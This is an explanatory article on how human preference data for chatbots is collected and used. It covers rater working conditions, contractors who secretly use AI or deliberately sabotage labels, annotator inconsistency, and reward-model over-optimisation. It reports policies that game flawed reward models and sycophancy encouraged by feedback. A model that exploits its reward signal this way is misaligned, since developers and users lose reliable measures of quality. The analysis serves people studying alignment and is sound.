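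Pay ranges from $15 an hour for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for some experts, according to Lu. Some assignments on OpenAI's models have reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). People who rated Google's chatbot in 2025 said wages started at $16 an hour, or $21 for a more skilled group known as "super raters".

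### Fifteen minutes to check an answer

Those Google raters described the job in unusual detail to Varsha Bansal of the Guardian, who interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company that rates Gemini's output and Google's AI search summaries. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Bansal quotes, reposted the full article (Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*).

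GlobalLogic started in 2023 with 25 super raters and expanded to almost 2,000. Many had been teachers, others were writers, and a few had doctorates in subjects such as physics. One worker did the usual task of choosing between two answers and also rated any violations of the guidelines, including factual errors and poor sourcing.

Raters commonly complained about lack of time. One started with 30 minutes per task, but after about six months she had only 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Reading two such answers takes around four minutes at an ordinary pace, which leaves about eleven to check them. She said the change made her doubt the quality of her work. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

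Employers can save money by shortening the timer. At $21 an hour, a 30-minute task costs $10.50 in wages and a 15-minute task costs $5.25. Hourly pay, which OpenAI used in its Reddit experiment, removes the worker's financial reason to rush, but a strict timer can bring back much of the pressure.

Employing experts doesn't ensure that they judge answers in their own field. In December 2024, according to TechCrunch, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts for lack of expertise, including prompts about health. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they lacked expertise in the rest. One super rater said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle, and had recently had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and maths. Jackson-Artis, a writer, found herself entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Raters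 in this position fall back on judging how an answer reads. Their notes help only if whoever uses the data takes account of them.

As part of the checking process, two raters who disagreed about a case met to agree on a rating. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their answers. Casilli thinks that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. A supplier that measures agreement after such meetings will overstate how much the raters agreed, and the buyer won't learn that two careful readers saw the case differently.

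Job security was also poor. Layoffs from the start of 2025 had cut GlobalLogic's raters to about 1,500 by September. When a rater leaves, the project loses someone who has learned the guidelines, and workers said the guidelines changed too quickly for even those who stayed to apply them consistently.

Google told the Guardian that the ratings help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, bad ratings would mostly distort Google's view of how good its chatbot is. They could still affect the chatbot indirectly, since developers use such measurements to decide what to fix. The ten unhappy workers, all from one supplier, also weren't a random sample, and nobody compared the accuracy of ratings made in 15 minutes with those made in 30.

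### Project Lily

OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes their work using leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system, actual user prompts and an interview with someone who works on them. The contractors choose a task from a dashboard, read what a user wrote (sometimes a whole conversation), and summarise what they think the user wants. They then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's replies.

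According to one guide, replies should be accurate, helpful and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also mark replies down for flattering the user or describing ChatGPT as if it were a person. OpenAI is evidently trying to use human feedback to reduce sycophancy, which human feedback can also encourage.

Real prompts have a clear advantage over invented ones because they reflect what people actually ask. They also separate the person asking from the person judging, as in Schulman's question. A contractor reading a stranger's business plan has no stake in hearing it praised, but has to guess what the stranger meant and never learns whether the advice worked. The written summary at least shows that guess, so a reviewer could catch a misreading.

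Human review can expose users' private information. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked before and where they may live. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, though OpenAI's description of the model warns that it can miss things. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and that it pointed to a help page after publication. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have switched the setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first.

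### Annotators who use AI, or don't read the answers

Eight days later, Cox (2026) published a second investigation, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. It cites an internal document according to which OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Three contractors on various projects told 404 Media that reviewers mustn't use AI in their work, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One of the contractors said that colleagues use it "all the time" and that doing so was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

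One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

Mercor employed two of the three. It told 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

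Using AI doesn't necessarily make a judgement worse. A good model may well be more accurate than a bored contractor with no background in the subject, and the makers of Olmo 3 used model judges openly. The problem is that the buyer has paid for an independent human opinion and doesn't know that it received something else. Annotators who consult the same chatbot will also tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote that would correct one careless person's error can't correct an error they all copied. Cox also worries about model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on text that other models wrote. Neither investigation shows that this has happened to OpenAI's models.

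Cox reports that a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, tried to sabotage the training by either ignoring the answers and choosing at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

Deliberate sabotage does more damage than inattention. Suppose one annotator in twenty picks between two answers at random. Half of those picks will be right by luck, so random picking will make about 2.5% of all labels wrong. If the same annotators always pick the worse answer, the figure is 5%. These numbers are illustrative. The investigation relies on four contractors and some internal documents. The accounts show that both AI use and sabotage happen, but nobody has published a measured rate of either.

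The employers may not know the rate themselves. Reviewers' instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers look for repetitive wording, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They mustn't tell contractors what gave them away, since that would make the next case harder to spot.

Most of those clues are in written critiques. A contractor who clicks at random, or who asks a chatbot which answer is better and waits a few minutes before clicking that answer, leaves no prose to inspect. A supplier can look for people whose choices often differ from everyone else's, but honest annotators also disagree frequently, so an unusual record may come from a very careful annotator rather than a cheat.

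## What an annotator's choice measures

Honest annotators who follow the same instructions still often choose different answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that two InstructGPT labellers comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### What a vote can fix

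Suppose that every comparison has one answer that most people would pick, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability *a*. Two annotators agree when both pick it or both miss it, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². An agreement rate of 0.73 gives *a* ≈ 0.84, so on these assumptions about one label in six goes against the majority view.

Buying more labels for each comparison makes the majority answer more likely to win. A vote of three picks it with probability *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*), or about 93%, and a vote of five picks it about 97% of the time. The developer pays three or five times as much per comparison and could have spent the extra money on new prompts.

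The calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, which they aren't. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of comparisons and that opinion on the other 54% is evenly split. Two annotators would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again gives an agreement rate of 73%. But adding more annotators wouldn't settle the disputed comparisons, because there is no majority view. Real preference data probably lies somewhere between these two cases, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell where.

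The assumption of independence matters even more. If the longer answer in each of a set of pairs is the worse one, and each annotator likes length enough to pick it 84% of the time, a vote of three will pick the worse answer 93% of the time. Voting has then made the labels worse, even though agreement looks just as good as before. The same applies to any other taste that annotators share, such as a liking for agreeable or confident answers.

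### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled view. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at another time. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

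Testing this on annotators requires data in which the same person judged the same thing more than once, and most preference datasets have little of it. Ghafouri and colleagues found two usable datasets. In PRISM, the source of Liu and colleagues' example question about South Africa's president, people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In PluriHarms (2026), 100 annotators, all based in the United States, scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The prompts were all in English, and nobody rated any answers.

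The team looked for pairs of similar items that one annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 36% of similar pairs had a gap that large. In PRISM, the team found 136 such pairs, but in about half of them the chatbot's answers were different, which justified different scores. After the team removed those, along with pairs whose answers came from different models, 44 pairs remained in which an annotator had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One annotator saw a chatbot respond to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

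Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four types:

- **No real opinion (25 cases).** The greeting is an example. The annotator had to enter a number and did so.
- **A preference made on the spot (14 cases).** One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. It may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- **An artefact of the measurement (4 cases).** A chatbot repeated the user's message back word for word, and the same annotator scored this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, presumably without reading it properly.
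- **A real preference that hasn't settled (1 case).** An annotator gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person.

The paper recommends that developers discard or downweight the first type, ask better questions to avoid the second, fix the task or screen annotators to prevent the third, and train on real preferences. A preference formed on the spot still carries some information, since someone who picks the same answer in three contexts out of four leans towards it.

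The sorting relied heavily on the researchers' judgement. They put all 18 cases of small talk into the first type because they couldn't think of any preference people might have about it. But PRISM's participants often scored several models' answers side by side, so they may have given a greeting a low score because it was duller than the one next to it. The team also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 25 out of 44 doesn't mean that most annotations reflect no preference.

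PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the team considered the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, the same annotator scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

Only some of these swings would cancel out in a vote. For a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators swung by more than 30 points, yet the average scores for the two versions were 48 and 49. About as many people swung that much on the reactor request, but the average fell from 80 to 65. The wording had pushed people in the same direction, so adding annotators would not have removed its effect.

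Ghafouri and colleagues write in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. These results are weaker than they sound, because the paper measures inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with how much that person's scores vary in general. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe requests can therefore look inconsistent, while one who gives everything on the theme a 95 looks consistent.

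The 13 points is the gap between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, with the more consistent half seeing more harm. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only six or seven points. To compare verdicts, the team simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to be these two counts added together, out of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent annotators would have changed about 11% of verdicts, most of them probably close calls.

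The authors concede that many RLHF comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They worry about questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. Even on these questions, annotators can't be answering purely at random. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual annotators were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which would be hard to achieve if individuals had no stable tendencies.

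Developers could measure the problem in their own data cheaply. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project collects 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, and showing annotators 5% of their items a second time would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. This would catch people who answer at random but miss those who consistently apply a different standard. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer every repeated item the same way each time and still disagree with each other.

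### Three psychiatrists

Hiring experts might solve this, since they share a training and a vocabulary. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this idea with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). The team wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist separately scored all 360 answers from one to five on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

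Their agreement was poor. The main statistic, the intraclass correlation, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53, which counts as fair. Another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and 0.67 is a common minimum for drawing conclusions. The highest alpha was 0.21, for active listening. For "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", it was −0.20, worse than chance.

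Interviews with the psychiatrists explain the negative figure. Rater C gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so 332 of the 360 got a 2. Rater A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives 3, which the scoring guide reserves for a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought this described the answers they had read.

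Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters disagreed on principle, and that more training or discussion would only have forced someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Rater A put safety first. Rater B cared most about whether a distressed person would go on to seek help, and pointed out that a safe answer can be so cold that the person closes the chat. Rater B also said that there is no objective test for a good response. Rater C stressed cultural context.

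For boundaries, this convincingly explains why the scores differed, but it is less convincing as proof that nothing could be done. The psychiatrists disagreed largely about whether a chatbot has to say that it is an AI. A developer could have settled that with one sentence in the instructions, and all three could then have applied the rule whether or not they liked it.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own scores a month later. The paper also reverses one of its own scales. It describes Rater C as seeing the most potential harm because this rater gave the highest harm scores, but in its scoring guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C saw the least. A rater can coherently judge an answer harmless but inadequate, but the paper attributes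 a different philosophy to Rater C.

The low agreement statistics also make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were. Rater C's average harm scores were above 4.7 out of 5. When most answers score near the top, the scores vary little, so the intraclass correlation can be low even if the raters are usually close. Scores were typically about half a point from the three raters' average. The gap was largest for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) and smallest for ADHD (0.46). It is worrying that the most dangerous subjects produced some of the most disagreement, but the difference is small.

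Preference data would avoid part of this problem. If one psychiatrist scores everything a point lower than another, their scores differ, but they may still pick the same answer from every pair. The study therefore doesn't show how often these three would have disagreed if they had compared answers instead. Comparisons wouldn't have fixed the boundaries score, though, because someone who gives nearly every answer a 2 has almost no basis for choosing between them.

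### Whose judgement the choice stands for

Whether the psychiatrists' disagreement is a problem depends on what the developer wanted from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator can have.

In the first, which Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. A good annotator picks what the designers would have, and the designers can overrule any choice they dislike. Coyne puts InstructGPT here because its makers wrote the instructions, answered labellers' questions about difficult cases, and favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The 73% agreement is therefore among labellers chosen partly for thinking alike.

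In the second role, annotators supply evidence about something the designers don't know, which may be a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or what a community believes or finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early assistant in this group because Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter the workers by agreement.

The third role is authority. The annotators have a right to decide because they represent the people affected, and their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. The group would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by its decision, so a few contractors hired through an agency don't qualify.

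Each role calls for a different response when annotators disagree:

| Role | What disagreement means | How to handle it | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Somebody has misjudged what the designers want | Check against the designers' own labels and correct | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | Somebody is mistaken | Choose qualified people and take the majority view | Is this medication dose correct? |
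| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Keep the percentage on each side | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? |
| Authority | People with a right to a say want different things | Use a fair decision rule, which may protect minorities | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? |

Agreement statistics are a useful quality check only for the first two rows. For the others, a developer that removes annotators for disagreeing discards the information it set out to collect.

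In practice, annotators may not know which role they have. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves open whether labellers should apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. Some of the disagreement in preference data may come from annotators answering different questions. That would explain why the disagreement is hard to remove by hiring better annotators.

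Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and giving each its own process, so that doctors check doses while a representative panel decides about politics. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne admits that the framework doesn't settle this and says only that the same three options apply.

Applied to the psychiatrists, the scheme separates three questions that an average score combines. A developer that only wants its own policy on disclaimers followed should state that policy. If it wants to know which kind of answer leads people to seek help, that is a factual question, and following up real users would give stronger evidence than three opinions. If the question is what vulnerable people are owed, psychiatrists are only one of the groups with a claim to be heard.

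### Weighting annotators by reliability

A popular technical remedy is to estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the more reliable ones more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested a version that assumes each comparison has a true preference that nobody observes directly. An algorithm infers these preferences from the annotators' votes, estimates how often each annotator matches the inferred preferences, and uses those estimates to improve the inferences. It repeats this until the estimates settle. If the most likely verdict on a pair is a tie, the method drops that pair.

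It then gives each remaining pair more weight in training the more strongly the reliable annotators agree on it. At the default setting of the paper's formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50, so the split pair still counts for more than half as much.

The team trained two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several human judgements for each comparison. They used direct preference optimisation and two related methods, each with and without reliability weighting, and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges the answers. Of the 36 scores, 32 were higher with weighting, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount.

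Most gains were small. With direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, reliability weighting raised the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. Ten of the 15 significant gains came with one training method, SimPO, which had performed badly on HelpSteer2 without the weighting. It cut the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. Weighting brought this back up to 25.6%, still below the untrained model. When the test corrected for length, the weighted model's win rate was higher than the untrained model's, at 40.3% compared with 30.3%.

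Much of the benefit may come from discarding disputed comparisons. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator had an equal say, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. In a separate test on the Llama model, estimating reliability without weighting pairs by agreement kept most of the gain, while weighting without estimating reliability gave almost none. Simply dropping the comparisons that annotators had marked as unsure helped less than the full method.

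The HelpSteer2 results also make it less clear what the method detects. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all ratings in the same position in the list as if they came from one person. Scores mostly improved anyway. They take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in how people rated, but it could also mean that knowing who is reliable matters less than removing the pairs people disagree on.

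The method measures an annotator's reliability by how well their choices fit with everyone else's. This is reasonable when most annotators are right and a few are careless, but it would have given a lower score to any psychiatrist whose standard differed from that of the other two. If all the annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the method will rate them as highly reliable.

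## How a reward model learns from comparisons and where it fails

A reward model condenses thousands of choices between answers into one scoring rule. This requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and developers usually use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that an annotator's choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

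P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The reward model assigns scores r_A and r_B to two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the gap r_A − r_B into the probability that annotators pick A. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two.

The developer doesn't know the scores, so training looks for ones that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is only 0.13. If it trails by two, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the scores about seven times as strongly. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks differently from the annotator, including those where the annotator clicked the wrong button.

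Liu and colleagues explain that the scoring layer can simply compute a weighted sum of the numbers the underlying language model uses to represent the prompt and answer (12,288 numbers for the largest GPT-3). Fitting only these weights would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but developers usually train the whole network.

A single score hides disagreement, much as averaging the psychiatrists' ratings did. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores instead. Excluding the 30% of pairs where its predictions were least certain raised its accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons from 80.8% to 88.1%.

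### Training the chatbot on the scores

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this objective, x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E means the average over many prompts and answers. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The developer sets τ, which controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from π_ref. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 0.05 in its main training runs.

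The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ)

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the nervous speaker a brisk answer and a warm one equally often, and the warm one scores 0.1 points higher. The ideal policy then chooses the warm answer 88% of the time with τ at 0.05, but only 55% of the time with τ at 0.5. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, usually with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in each step.

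Direct preference optimisation rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the ideal policy. An answer's reward equals τ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the constant cancels when two answers are compared. The developer can therefore use the first term in place of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the chatbot itself on the annotators' choices, including any errors in them.

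### Random errors and shared ones

Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of labels get flipped at random, perhaps because people are rushing. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05.

| True preference for A | Share of labels for A after 20% flips | True score gap | Learned score gap |
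|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

With enough labels, random flips don't change which answer scores higher, but they shrink the gaps between scores, especially for the strongest preferences. A nearly unanimous preference, perhaps for an answer that avoids a dangerous mistake, ends up with a gap only slightly larger than that of an ordinary 90% preference. More labels would measure the shrunken gap more precisely but wouldn't restore the true one, although a developer who knew the flip rate could correct for it.

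More labels can't remove a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.62 points higher, when the two scores should be equal. Extra labels only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested random errors on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, performance followed much the same trend even when noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. This was a fairly gentle test because the noise was more likely to change labels on close pairs, where a mistake matters least, and didn't include any shared bias.

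### When a rising score stops meaning better answers

Reinforcement learning steers a chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Lambert's RLHF Book calls this over-optimisation and distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised chatbot gets better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what users want.

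Lambert describes an early experiment with Anthropic's first assistant. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the chatbot against only one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer raised the chatbot's score on the other.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a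 proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI had also tried on Reddit summaries. Best-of-n sampling keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest, which shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n without any training.

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the change in gold reward well:

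- **Best-of-n sampling:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and its data.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n curve gives a gain of 0.75 at d = 1, a peak of 1 at d = 2, 0.75 again at d = 3, and zero at d = 4. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than those of the untouched model, even though the proxy's score may still be climbing. In this example, the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers, and the gain reaches zero only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

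The decline is more gradual for reinforcement learning. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning isn't safer, though, because it also moves much further from the starting model to get the same improvement.

Random noise alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent noise of the same size, half of any apparent gain would be real, so true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the added length has stopped helping.

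The KL penalty limited how far the policy drifted, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings, and Lambert writes in his book that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the value of collecting fresh labels. If a developer covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. This is an argument for the repeated rounds of labelling that Anthropic and Meta paid for, but Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

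The synthetic design measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model that supplied its labels. In real RLHF, the labels can also depart from what people want, because annotators sometimes pick an answer that only looks right. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that the experiment couldn't reveal. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than the curves show.

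*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that direct preference optimisation and similar methods also over-optimise. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods' results well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the dataset justifies the same small increase. Their experiments support the predicted link between data and achievable reward, but they again used a gold model, and they reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences and real policy training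 to future work.

Over-optimisation also affects generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering, then used it to train a policy. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was rated 542. Whether the trained judge beat the off-the-shelf one therefore depended on when training stopped. Judges that answered without reasoning didn't have this problem, and the trained one stayed ahead throughout.

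### How accurate reward models are

Benchmarks test reward models on pairs or groups of answers where the better one is already known. In RewardBench 2, a reward model scores four answers to a prompt and must give the correct one the highest score, so random guessing would get 25%. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, covering factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions. A sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green or the reverse.

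An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork had the highest score in their 2025 results, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Its overall score was still the second highest in a comparison published in *Skill-RM* (2026).

Reward models do worse at predicting what people prefer than at spotting correct answers. Wang and colleagues tested about two dozen reward models on a set of human choices between two answers, and accuracy ranged from 52% to 71%. Being good at spotting correct answers evidently doesn't guarantee being good at this task, since one model that scored 76.7% on RewardBench 2 got only 52.3% here, where random guessing would get 50%.

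But 71% may be closer to the limit than it sounds. If these people disagreed as often as InstructGPT's labellers, even a perfect model of majority opinion would match an individual's choice only between 73% of the time, if the disagreement is concentrated in some pairs, and 84%, if it is spread evenly.

Accuracy also drops when style and substance conflict. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was right on 88.9% of easy pairs but only 42.1% of hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. That model scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2, so a respectable average can hide a systematic bias. A newer Skywork model scored 93.5% on the hard pairs, so developers can largely fix this weakness.

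Reward models still have difficulty with tastes that differ between users. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether they can adapt to different stylistic preferences when the answers are equally correct. The best of 24 models picked the answer the user preferred in about 70% of pairs, but in only 49% of larger groups.

### Why a better benchmark score may not give a better chatbot

Developers mainly want to know which reward model will produce the best chatbot, but benchmarks predict this poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

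Malik and colleagues tested this for their own benchmark, RewardBench 2. When they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tests, benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests, while a version trained by direct preference optimisation on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the chatbot to about the same level, close to 60.3.

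Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They came from a different line of models than the chatbot, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

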